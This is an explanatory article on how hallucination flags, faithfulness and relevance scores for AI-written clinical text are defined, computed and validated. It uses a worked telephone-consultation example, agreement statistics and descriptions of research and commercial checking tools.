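# Hallucination flags, faithfulness scores and confidence scores in clinical AI: what they measure and how reliable they are

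## What do these scores claim to measure?

Hallucination flags, faithfulness scores and confidence scores are automatic signals of the quality of medical text written by AI systems. Most of these systems run on large language models (LLMs), which generate text by predicting likely continuations. Clinicians use them to draft visit notes, summarise records and answer medical questions. The output is fluent whether or not it is right, so developers have added software to check it. A hallucination flag is a yes/no mark on a sentence, a claim or a whole document. A faithfulness score is a number for how much of a text is supported by its source, which is the material the text should be based on, such as a transcript, a patient's record or a set of retrieved articles. A relevance score is a number for how closely an answer addresses the question, or how closely retrieved text bears on it. Self-reported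 confidence is the number a model gives when someone asks how sure it is of its answer.

It is tempting to take all of these as measures of how far to trust the text. Each of them measures something narrower.

### The texts, and who sees the scores

According to *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, ambient AI scribes run in the background of a visit, capture the conversation between patient and clinician, and arrange what is medically relevant as a note. The clinician then edits and signs it. Providers in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note before submission. People formally evaluate far fewer notes, and automatic scoring is an attempt to cover the rest. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe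 during a two-month pilot in 2024 and rated 356 of them (4.7%) for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias.

A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened between admission and going home. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested a tool that drafts it inside Epic's record system (at least one author is affiliated with Epic). The tool first condensed each long note, then merged the results into daily summaries, and wrote its draft from the early summaries plus the changes from one day to the next. A draft could therefore be faithful to its immediate source and still depart from the patient's record. Summarizing summaries frequently led to errors of chronology.

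A radiology impression is the short conclusion of an imaging report. It answers the clinical question and is often the only part that the referring clinician reads closely. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) had two models write impressions from the findings section and scored them by similarity to the radiologist's original. They used ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, and BERTScore, which compares meaning through numerical representations of the words. In one case, the radiologist had written that the chest angiogram was negative, while GPT-4o wrote that there was no embolism, no nodule or airspace disease, and a mildly enlarged heart. GPT-4o's impression scored 0.087 out of 1. A radiologist reviewed GPT-4o's 50 lowest-scoring impressions and found poor prioritisation or redundant detail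 in 37 and hallucinated findings in only 5. Similarity to a reference text is easy to compute but does not measure faithfulness, and Sorin and colleagues warn that it does not reliably pick up negation errors or harmful omissions.

The last kind of text is an answer with retrieved sources. In this method, known as retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a record or a library and the model writes an answer from the results. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report deploying such an assistant in a Belgian university hospital, where it drew on patient data, local clinical documents and medical literature. In one month, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke that answers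 questions about a single patient's record and links every claim to its source data with an inline citation. Unlike a score, a citation leaves the reader to check the claim, though it makes checking quicker.

The clinician may never see a score. Abridge, which sells AI scribes, describes a two-part system in its white paper *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*. One model looks for unsupported claims in a first draft, and a second system corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the alarm before the clinician opens the note. Microsoft documents a comparable filter for hallucinations and omissions in answers that its Information Assist feature draws from external sources. Other designs show the signal to the reader. *CARE* (2026) describes a layer that flags suspect sentences and possible omissions in a medical summary while the clinician reviews it. *Comparing performance of seven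 fine-tuned open-source large language models* proposes giving each generated statement a confidence score, then either flagging low-scoring statements for the reader or suppressing them.

The other audience is developers and hospital evaluators, who often compare systems long after the visit using an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that such judges go through an intermediate "silent mode" before they enter care, scoring real cases without showing the results to the treating clinicians. How reliable a score needs to be depends on who uses it. A clinician has to deal with every false alarm, but an evaluator comparing two versions of a scribe over a thousand notes can tolerate false alarms if they fall evenly on both versions.

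### One telephone call, five properties

Take an invented telephone consultation. A patient reports three days of cough and mentions that she is allergic to penicillin. The clinician prescribes doxycycline, an antibiotic outside the penicillin family, at 200 mg on the first day and then 100 mg daily, five days in all, and asks her to call if she becomes breathless. The AI scribe drafts a note that makes five claims, a claim being one simple statement that a reader can check by itself:

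1. She has had a cough for three days.
2. Her chest is clear on examination.
3. She has acute bronchitis.
4. She is to take doxycycline, 200 mg and then 100 mg daily, for five days in all.
5. She should call if she becomes breathless.

The note leaves out the allergy. Nobody could have examined her chest over the telephone. Nobody said "bronchitis", though a clinician might well infer it from the transcript.

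Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the note's claims, whether or not the source is right. The claims about the cough, the doxycycline and the advice to call are faithful because they are in the transcript, but the chest examination was invented. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of scribes, lists examinations that never occurred, like this one, among the failures clinicians have encountered in practice.

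Correctness is agreement with the facts about the patient or with current medical knowledge. Researchers on language models usually call it factuality. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) draws the usual distinction between factuality, which is consistency with world knowledge, and faithfulness, which is alignment with one specific input. If the patient misremembers and the cough actually began eight days ago, the first claim is faithful but wrong. An unfaithful claim can also be correct. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that summarised a news article about a London mayoral election and added the correct year, 2016, which the article did not mention. More than 90% of the additions from outside the article were erroneous in that study, but it tested one-sentence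 news summaries by models that are now many generations old, so the figure does not carry over to clinical notes.

The claim about the invented examination is also incorrect, even if the patient's lungs were clear, because it reports an examination that never took place.

Completeness is whether the text contains the important information in its source. An omission, such as the missing allergy, is a failure of completeness. This omission doesn't make the current prescription unsafe, since doxycycline is not a penicillin, but it could endanger the patient if the next prescriber relies on the note. Omissions are hard to define because a summary is meant to leave things out, and the definition depends on which information counts as important. The standard that Small and colleagues wrote for hospital courses calls for a thorough account of presentation, treatment and resolution, but also for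 only relevant information.

For notes, relevance is close to what clinicians' rating forms call usefulness. The form used in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes the ideal note as "extremely relevant" under that heading. For answers, relevance means fit to the question. If another doctor later asks a record assistant whether this patient has any drug allergies, and it replies that she took doxycycline for five days, the reply could be faithful and correct but useless. The note itself has no relevance defect, but it would have one if the patient had mentioned her holiday plans and the note had included them.

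Unlike the other four, confidence is a rating the model gives its own answer, and a model can give the chest examination 95%. These ratings are judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out to be right.

| Content of the note | In the transcript? | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of cough | Yes | None |
| Chest clear on examination | No, invented | Faithfulness and correctness |
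| Acute bronchitis | Not stated, can be inferred | Faithfulness, under a strict rule; correctness unknown |
| Doxycycline regimen | Yes | None |
| Call if breathless | Yes | None |
| Penicillin allergy (left out) | Yes | Completeness |

In evaluations, AI summaries have scored well on one of these properties and worse on another, a difference that a single quality score would have hidden. In the study by Small and colleagues, resident physicians edited 100 pairs of hospital courses, one AI draft and one physician's text for each admission, and attending physicians compared the results without knowing which was which. They rated the edited AI versions as more complete (by 3.0 points on a scale from −10 to 10) but slightly worse (by about 1 point) on freedom from confabulation, another word for hallucination. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*,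 a study at a Dutch hospital, the median correctness of AI summaries was 5 out of 5 in every department that the subgroup analysis covered, but 20 summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of those 20 were missing the clinical course.

### Contradictions, additions and omissions

A note can be unfaithful to its source by contradicting it, adding to it or leaving part of it out. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, defines all three errors. An unsupported assertion is a fact in the summary that the record does not contain. A contradiction occurs when the record and the summary both address an item but conflict on it. An omission is an item that the record documents and the summary does not.

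In the telephone example, the chest examination is an unsupported addition. If the note had read "no known drug allergies", that would be a contradiction. It would be worse than the omission, because a blank might prompt the next prescriber to ask about allergies, and a false denial would discourage the question. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a real case in which the summary described a patient's narrowed aortic valve as "severe" where the record had "moderate", an error that could push a physician towards the wrong treatment.

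Whether a note counts as contradicting the source can also depend on how much of the source the checker reads. Abridge gives the example of a patient who says her antidepressant is Prozac and a moment later corrects herself to Lexapro. One line of the transcript supports a note that lists Prozac, but the conversation as a whole contradicts it.

Much of the technical literature uses another pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, whose meaning has shifted slightly. Maynez and colleagues, in their study of summaries, defined an intrinsic hallucination as one that misrepresents material from the document, as when a summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" although the article named him only as a candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* uses "intrinsic" only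 for outputs that directly contradict the source. The two definitions of "intrinsic" mostly overlap, but a summary can muddle two facts from a document without contradicting any one sentence in it.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who all worked for the scribe company Tortus, give the most detailed counts of hallucinations by type in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mostly mock primary-care consultations under 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against its transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations: 82 fabrications, 56 negations of a clinically relevant fact, 33 that mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 that supplied a cause nobody had stated.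 The researchers found the negations the most worrying because these contradicted what the patient and doctor had said and appeared mostly in the plan section of the note.

The same doctors marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omitted. The two percentages have different denominators, so it is better to compare the raw counts, in which omissions outnumber hallucinations by nearly nine to one. The doctors called an error major if it could change diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Asgari and colleagues treat hallucinations as more dangerous because 44% of them were major, against 17% of omissions. But there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. One lost fact may take up several transcript sentences, so the true ratio of omissions to hallucinations is probably smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for major hallucinations to outnumber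 major omissions. Asgari and colleagues class missing allergies as omitted background history, and one of their improved prompts told the model always to document whether drug allergies were present.

The remaining claim is the diagnosis of acute bronchitis. Maynez and colleagues do not count a claim as hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document, but this rule classifies the diagnosis only if readers agree on what can be inferred. Abridge uses five levels of support: direct support, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned, and contradiction. An inference is reasonable if most clinicians would feel confident making it from the transcript alone. Abridge's example is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about metformin, a diabetes drug, and HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar control. The bronchitis diagnosis has weaker support, because a three-day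 cough, an antibiotic and a warning about breathlessness would also fit a suspected pneumonia. A careful reviewer could therefore rate it "questionable".

Other teams define hallucination differently. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) defined it as information that a listener could not verify in the call audio. Their raters penalised a summary that named hepatic encephalopathy (confusion due to liver failure) when the patient's doctor had mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state, although they did not consider such inferences inaccurate. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* instead explicitly allows common inferences, such as anaemia from a low haemoglobin. A review standard is a rule that decides which suspected errors count as errors,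 and the telephone note has one hallucination or two depending on the standard used. Heydari and Alavi (2026) reviewed 21 sources in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* and found no consensus on the definition.

### The statistics

Studies of these checks rely on a handful of statistics, which are easiest to understand with counts. Suppose an automatic check goes through 10,000 note sentences containing 150 hallucinations, close to the rate that Asgari and colleagues found.

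Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real errors that the check flags. If it flags 135 of the 150 errors, its sensitivity is 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound sentences that it flags by mistake. At 5%, the check wrongly flags about 493 of the other 9,850 sentences. Some papers give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that point to a real error, which here is 135 out of 628, or 21%. A clinician reviewing the flags would find nothing wrong nearly four times out of five, even though the check has high sensitivity and a low false-alarm rate.

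Positive predictive value depends on how common errors are. With 1,500 hallucinations in the same 10,000 sentences, the same check would reach 76%. Researchers often build test sets by planting errors, so positive predictive value will look far better on those sets than in a clinic where errors are rare.

Most checks produce a score and turn it into a flag by comparing it with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the check gives a randomly chosen unsupported claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC does not depend on how common errors are, so when errors are rare, most flags can still be false alarms even if the AUC is high.

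All of these need somebody to say which errors are real, normally clinicians, and clinicians disagree. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce given how often each rater uses each verdict, and divides by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

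kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the study of transfer calls by Wrenn and colleagues, pairs of raters gave identical scores 62% of the time, yet the average kappa was 0.19, even with a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses on a five-point scale. Scores averaged 4.6 out of 5, and when nearly everyone gives fours and fives, raters match often by chance. The kappas were also unstable, ranging from −0.23 to 1, because no pair of raters shared more than two calls.

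Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, and the difference is large when errors are rare. Suppose two clinicians review the same 100 claims and each marks 5 as hallucinations, with only 2 in common. They agree on 94 claims, the 2 that both marked and the 92 that neither did. Kappa is 0.37, because it estimates chance agreement at 90.5%: two people who each pass 95% of claims would agree on most of them by chance. AC1 calculates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of claims marked, here 0.05. Chance agreement is then 9.5%, and AC1 is 0.93.

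The kappa of 0.37 is a better guide than the AC1 of 0.93 to whether two clinicians would find the same errors. These two clinicians agreed on only two of the eight claims that at least one of them marked, and the AC1 mostly reflects their agreement about sound claims. Statisticians designed AC1 to address a real problem with kappa, which can fall very low when nearly all verdicts are the same, even though the raters rarely differ.

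## How are faithfulness and relevance scores computed?

Every automatic check compares a text with something else. The oldest methods compare an AI summary with one written by a person, and most newer ones compare it with the source. Methods also differ in how much text they check at a time and in how they decide whether two passages match. Because of these differences, the same summary can fail one check and pass another.

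### Overlap with a reference text

ROUGE is the word-overlap score that Sorin and colleagues applied to radiology impressions. Suppose the clinician's note of the telephone call reads "She is allergic to penicillin" and an AI draft reads "She is not allergic to penicillin". The draft is dangerously wrong, but it contains all five of the clinician's words, and five of its six words appear in the clinician's sentence. ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, takes the harmonic mean of these two shares and gives 0.91 out of 1. A draft that reads "Penicillin allergy noted" is accurate but scores only 0.25, because it shares just one word with the clinician's sentence.

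BERTScore fixes part of the problem by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings, so it can match "allergy" with "allergic". But neither BERTScore nor ROUGE compares the summary with the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, point out that a summary can earn a high ROUGE score by covering the same content as the reference while adding details that the source lacks. If the reference also contains such details, repeating them raises the ROUGE score.

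Both measures also require a reference note. Researchers can take one from an archive, but there is none after a real visit because the scribe is meant to save the clinician from writing it.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two passages and estimates whether the first implies the second. It usually outputs one of three labels: entailment, contradiction, or neutral (neither). If the first passage is the telephone transcript, the model should label the advice to call if breathless as entailment, the clear chest as neutral, and "No known drug allergies" as contradiction.

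FactCC, an early check of this type, labels each summary sentence as either consistent or inconsistent with the source. Katwe and colleagues object that a yes/no label cannot separate a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication. Long transcripts and patient records are also difficult for entailment models, which are trained mostly on pairs of short passages. SummaC, a method from 2022, splits the source and the summary into sentences, scores every pair of source and summary sentences, and keeps the best score for each summary sentence. Its simplest version averages those best scores to get the summary's overall score.

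This works for the three days of cough, but less well if the clinician named doxycycline in one sentence and gave the dose in another, because no single sentence then supports the whole claim. In Abridge's example of the patient who corrected "Prozac" to "Lexapro", the best-matching sentence supports the wrong drug. AlignScore, a later method, learns a more general score for how well a text agrees with its source, using question answering and information retrieval as well as entailment.

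Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, show how much the result depends on what counts as the source. They had three language models write 4,500 patient summaries from 500 partly synthetic menstrual-health records, then tested every claim with a small entailment model for medical text. Only "entailment" counted as support, so neutral claims and contradictions were both scored as unsupported. On average, 24% of claims were unsupported when the models had a plain prompt, compared with 18% when they were instructed to keep to the record and given lay definitions of medical terms.

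Some of those summaries gave the patient the definitions, such as that heart rate variability is the variation in time between heartbeats. When the check used only the record as its source, it marked these explanations as unsupported. After the definitions were added to the source, the unsupported share fell clearly for all three models, although the summaries had not changed. Ayadi and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with the verdicts, so they could not tell how many of the remaining flags were right.

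### Matching medical concepts

MedCAT, a tool from 2021, finds mentions of conditions, drugs and procedures in clinical text and links each one to an entry in a medical vocabulary, so that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" count as the same thing. A check can then list concepts that appear in the output but not in the source, or the reverse. For the telephone note, this would flag acute bronchitis. A check that compares only concepts would miss a wrong dose of doxycycline, because the drug is in both texts.

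Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used MedCAT to help a Llama model correct discharge instructions it had written from real hospital courses. They compared MedCAT with a prompted detector, a language model given a list of hallucination types to look for. Clinicians who did not know which system had produced each text counted 29 hallucinations in the first drafts, 31 after the model revised them without a detector, 25 after it revised them with MedCAT's flags, and 22 after it revised them with the prompted detector's flags.

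The researchers also trained the model to prefer the versions it had revised with MedCAT's help, which brought the count down to 15. Unsupported facts fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8. One would expect this pattern from a check that looks for concepts and ignores the claims made about them. However, direct revision with MedCAT's flags left only one contradiction, so the evidence is mixed, and all these counts are small.

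Matching terms also produces false alarms. Ayadi and colleagues searched their summaries for disease names that were absent from the record. Nearly all the flagged terms were "pregnancy" or "ectopic pregnancy", which the summaries had mentioned while explaining fertility. These flags initially made it seem that the more careful prompts led models to invent more diagnoses. Without those two terms, the rate was at most 0.6% for any model and prompt.

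Another approach uses attention weights from the model that writes the summary. As a language model generates each word, it assigns these weights to all the words before it. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) calculates the share of attention that falls on the source rather than on the model's own earlier output, then averages it over each sentence. A low share suggests that the model made little use of the source for that sentence. But a model can attend to a line and still misreport it, so a high share doesn't show that the sentence is faithful, and *AgenticSum* adds an entailment check. The method requires access to the model's internal values, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet will rarely have.

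### Splitting the text into claims

One sentence of a note can contain both a true statement and a false one, so many recent checks first split the text into claims. FActScore, from 2023, breaks a text into "atomic" facts and checks each against a trusted body of evidence. VeriFact applies the same idea to hospital records. Developers of retrieval systems probably most often encounter the version in Ragas, an open-source toolkit that Es, James and colleagues (2023) built and described in a paper of the same name.

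Ragas uses two prompts. The first tells a language model to create one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. The second gives the model the source and the list of statements, and asks for a short explanation and then a yes/no verdict on each. The score is a simple fraction:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The current Ragas documentation page, *Faithfulness*, illustrates the score with an answer that says Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879, when the source gives 14 March. The country is right and the date is wrong, so the score is 0.5. Ragas also lets developers replace the language model in the second step with a small classifier that the company Vectara trained to detect hallucinations.

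Under a strict rule, the transcript supports three of the telephone note's five claims, and the score is 3/5, or 0.60. If the rule allows reasonable inference and the checker accepts the bronchitis, it is 4/5, or 0.80. A third option is to give half credit for partial support:

faithfulness = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

With bronchitis as the one partly supported claim, this gives 3.5/5, or 0.70.

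The choice of one half is arbitrary. Ragas also uses it in another metric, which compares answers with a reference. Mastra, a toolkit for developers, gives a default weight of 0.3 to statements that its relevance scorer marks "unsure". Ayadi and colleagues give no credit unless the source entails the claim.

The weight given to partial matches noticeably changes recall in TBFact, a metric from *Towards Robust Evaluation of Multi-Agent Systems in Clinical Settings* (Qiu, Schettini and colleagues, 2025). They developed it at Microsoft to test the company's own software, which writes patient histories for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists discuss how to treat a cancer. TBFact labels each claim as fully, partly or not entailed. Precision is the share of the output's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's facts that the output contains. Recall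 of the important facts was about 0.94 when partial matches counted in full and 0.84 when they received partial credit. If that credit was a half, the histories contained about 74% of the important facts in full and another 20% only in part.

In this test, TBFact compared claims with a summary by clinicians rather than with the patient's record. One history listed the results of several tests on tumour tissue, and TBFact rated the claim partly entailed because the summary mentioned only some of those results. Qiu and colleagues then compared every claim with the full data for each patient, and 97% matched at least one item. The other 3% often combined information from several documents, but the check compared each claim with one document at a time. Two trained medical scribes also reviewed TBFact's work and judged 88% of its support verdicts correct.

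A faithfulness score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. Suppose the telephone note reads: "Three days of cough, chest clear. Acute bronchitis, for doxycycline 200 mg then 100 mg daily, five days in all. To call if breathless." A checker that treats each sentence as one claim will reject the first because of the chest examination and, under a strict rule, the second because of the diagnosis. A checker that splits the text very finely would count the doxycycline regimen as four claims (the drug, the first dose, the later dose and the duration) and the whole note as eight.

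| How the checker splits the note | Score, strict rule | Score, inference allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sentences | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 2 of 3 (0.67) |
| 5 claims | 3 of 5 (0.60) | 4 of 5 (0.80) |
| 8 claims | 6 of 8 (0.75) | 7 of 8 (0.88) |

The note has the same invented chest examination in every row, but a threshold that flags scores below 0.70 would not flag every row. It would flag the three-sentence version under either rule and the eight-claim version under neither. Whether it flags the five-claim version depends on how the rule treats the bronchitis claim. A threshold of 0.80 would also flag the eight-claim version under the strict rule.

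Splitting text into finer claims also reduces the effect of each error on the score. If the scribe had written 200 mg daily throughout, the strict score would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 with five claims, because the whole regimen would fail. With eight claims, it would fall only from 0.75 to 0.63. A scribe can also raise its score by adding trivial facts from the transcript, because the formula weights a claim about the patient's choice of pharmacy the same as one about a drug dose.

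Many checkers have a second threshold inside the first step of the calculation. An entailment model typically returns a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a claim counts as supported. If the model gives the bronchitis claim a probability of 0.55, the claim counts as supported with a cut-off of 0.5 but as a hallucination with a cut-off of 0.6. Two products that both report "80% faithful" can therefore be using different standards of support.

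### One judge or a panel

The simplest method evaluates the output as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. A developer gives an LLM judge the source, the output and a definition of faithfulness, and asks for a verdict or a score from 0 to 10. This takes a single request but doesn't give the reader a list of claims to inspect.

Es and colleagues compared this with their own method on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one answer with access to the page and one without, and two annotators decided which was more faithful to the page. The claim-by-claim score agreed with the annotators 95% of the time, and a direct score from 0 to 10 agreed 72% of the time. When simply asked to choose between the answers, the model agreed with the annotators 54% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

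That is good evidence that splitting helped GPT-3.5, which all three methods used. It provides little evidence about current models or medicine. An answer written without the source is also much easier to spot than one altered dose in a long note.

A panel of models can also judge faithfulness by vote. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from different companies on summaries of cancer research. The models extracted 19,646 facts from 226 summaries, and each model voted on whether the original paper's title and abstract supported each fact. A fact counted as a hallucination if at least three of the five models rejected it. Some of the researchers work for Pfizer and for the research software company Digital Science.

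By this measure, 9.6% of the facts in the AI summaries were hallucinations, compared with 40.6% in plain-language summaries by human authors. This difference is not good evidence that people invent more, because the check counts anything missing from a paper's abstract as unsupported, even if it is true or comes from the body of the paper. Stenzl and colleagues suggest that the human authors added background to help lay readers. The two groups of summaries also covered different papers.

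The researchers tested the panel in two ways. First, they had GPT-4o alter facts slightly, moderately or to the point of contradiction, and the models accepted a smaller share as the changes grew. Then human experts labelled 631 facts, some original and some altered. The experts could call a fact "partly ok", but the researchers counted these facts as "ok", giving full credit for partial support. They also excluded facts that an expert felt unable to judge and those that only one expert had reviewed.

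Agreement between the panel and the experts reached a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.43 among the experts and 0.40 among the models. This is plausible because a vote can even out the errors of individual judges. But 0.67 was the best result from several voting rules. It required four of the five models to accept a fact, which is stricter than the rule used for the hallucination rates. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers compared the rules on the same facts. The stricter rules did reduce the share of claims that the panel accepted and the experts rejected.

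### Relevance scores

The best-known relevance score works backwards from the answer. In Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, a language model reads the answer and writes questions that it might be answering, three by default. The software turns these and the user's real question into embeddings and measures how similar they are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The score is the average:

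answer relevance = average cosine similarity between the question asked and each generated question

The idea is that a good answer contains enough information to reconstruct the question. If someone asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer says only that it is in western Europe, the generated questions will all be about location and the score will drop. However, the score has no natural unit, and a value below 1 doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw. In the documentation's example, a correct and complete answer about the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917.

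An answer that gives the wrong dose can still be fully relevant. Suppose a doctor asks the record assistant how much doxycycline the patient takes after the first day. A language model would generate almost the same questions from the correct answer, "100 mg daily after the first day", as from the wrong answer, "400 mg daily after the first day", so both would score about the same. Ragas states that the metric does not evaluate factual accuracy. The metric does work for the earlier reply, which answered a question about allergies by reporting five days of doxycycline, because the generated questions would be about treatment rather than allergies.

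An assistant can get a low relevance score for correctly saying that it cannot answer. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* documents an independent version of the metric that copies the Ragas prompt and follows its main steps. While generating the questions, the language model also marks whether the answer is noncommittal, and if it marks every attempt that way, the software sets the score to 0. Suppose the doctor asks how the patient's chest sounded, but nobody examined her. The assistant should say that it cannot tell. If the model classes this as noncommittal, it scores 0, the same as an evasive answer to a question that the record does settle. "Her chest was clear" would score high, even though it is made up. A developer who chose between two assistants on relevance alone could therefore end up with the one that makes up examination findings.

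A bare refusal makes no claims about the patient, so the faithfulness formula divides zero by zero. The developer has to decide whether to score the refusal as perfect, score it as a failure or exclude it.

Another score applies to the retrieved passages. Es and colleagues had a language model copy out the sentences that could help answer the question, then divided their number by the number of sentences retrieved:

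context relevance = useful sentences / all retrieved sentences

If the assistant retrieves the whole telephone transcript to answer the question about allergies, and only one of its 40 sentences mentions penicillin, context relevance is 0.025, though the answer may still be perfect. The score measures how much of the retrieved text is relevant, so it cannot show whether the search missed something. A search that returned only the penicillin sentence would score 1 even if an older letter in the record mentioned a second allergy.

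On the Wikipedia questions, the Ragas relevance scores agreed with the annotators 78% of the time for answers and 70% for retrieved passages, less often than the faithfulness scores did. Es and colleagues observed that ChatGPT often struggled to select the crucial sentences, especially from longer passages, which could be a problem with medical records because they are long.

Relevance scores have had little clinical validation. Stenzl and colleagues tested relevance by ranking, without using the Ragas formula. They took scientific and plain-language summaries of 50 abstracts and made two worse versions of each by leaving out important information or adding irrelevant details. Five models and three experts ranked each set of three. Weighted kappa was 0.36 among the models, 0.16 between the models and the experts, and 0.11 among the experts. Stenzl and colleagues point out that the models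 agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another, but this is weak evidence in the models' favor. The experts agreed so little, even though two of the three summaries had been deliberately made worse, that their rankings are a poor standard for testing any score.

The same study scored readability with the Flesch formula, which uses only sentence length and syllables per word. Higher scores mean easier text. The AI plain-language summaries had a median of 42.3, compared with 28.8 for human-written ones and 25.5 for the original abstracts. A score between 30 and 50 still counts as difficult. No readers took part in this test. Ayadi and colleagues note that such formulas can rate "ptosis" (a drooping eyelid) as easier than "congratulations" because it has fewer syllables.

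Stenzl and colleagues propose showing readers all three results beside a summary, for example 90% for faithfulness, 80% for relevance and 45% for readability, and marking the unfaithful facts in the text. The marks could be useful, but the percentages are not comparable, though they look it, because faithfulness is a share of claims and readability comes from a formula that can go below zero.

### What commercial tools return

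Hospitals and software companies can also buy these checks from the large cloud providers, which usually call faithfulness "groundedness". The providers document the inputs and outputs in some detail.

Microsoft's check takes a text, one or more sources, and a setting that marks the content as medical or generic. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns a yes/no result and a slower one that explains what is wrong with each flagged passage. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the response also includes the ungrounded passages and the proportion of the text they make up. When Microsoft introduced the check in 2024, it said the check used an entailment model with the usual three verdicts.

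An optional feature rewrites the flagged text to match the source. In Microsoft's medical example, the summary gives the patient's name as Kevin but the source has Jane, so the software changes Kevin to Jane. The correction is right only if the source has the right name, and Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

Amazon's check returns two scores from 0 to 1, one for grounding and one for relevance, and the customer sets a minimum for each. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a source that says London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. If a user asks for the capital of Japan, the answer "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. The documentation describes any response that scores below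 either minimum as a hallucination, so the second answer would count as one even though it is true.

AWS sells the check in two tiers that differ in how they treat inferences, the issue that divides reviewers of the bronchitis diagnosis. The Classic tier, which is the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. The Standard tier supports responses that contain reasoning. AWS warns that the same response can score differently in the two tiers and tells customers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching. The source can be up to 100,000 characters long and the response up to 5,000, or roughly 800 words. A long discharge summary would exceed the response limit.

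Google's check returns a support score that rises with the fraction of claims that the source supports. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* explains that the software treats each sentence as one claim, like the coarsest split in the table above. It also describes the support score as an indication of the response's "overall accuracy", which a comparison with a source cannot establish. The software attaches citations to the sentences it classifies as supported. Customers can set a threshold for these citations, and a higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable ones. The default is 0.6, according to the Japanese edition of the page, Google Cloud's *RAG でグラウンディングを確認する*. The software first filters out sentences that it classifies as not needing a check, so these get no score.

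Scribe makers have their own checks, such as Abridge's detector and the filter on Microsoft's Information Assist. Information Assist gets its external answers through Microsoft's healthcare agent service. Microsoft lists a search for the passage behind each claim and several other safeguards for that service. One checks that any clinical codes in the output, such as diagnosis codes, exist and fit the context, though a code that passes can still be wrong for the patient.

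## How often do automated checks agree with clinicians?

An automated check can work as documented and still disagree with clinicians who read the same text. Measuring how often they disagree takes a lot of clinicians' time. For *VeriFact* (2025), Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues had 25 clinicians compare 13,290 statements from hospital courses with the patients' records. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict.

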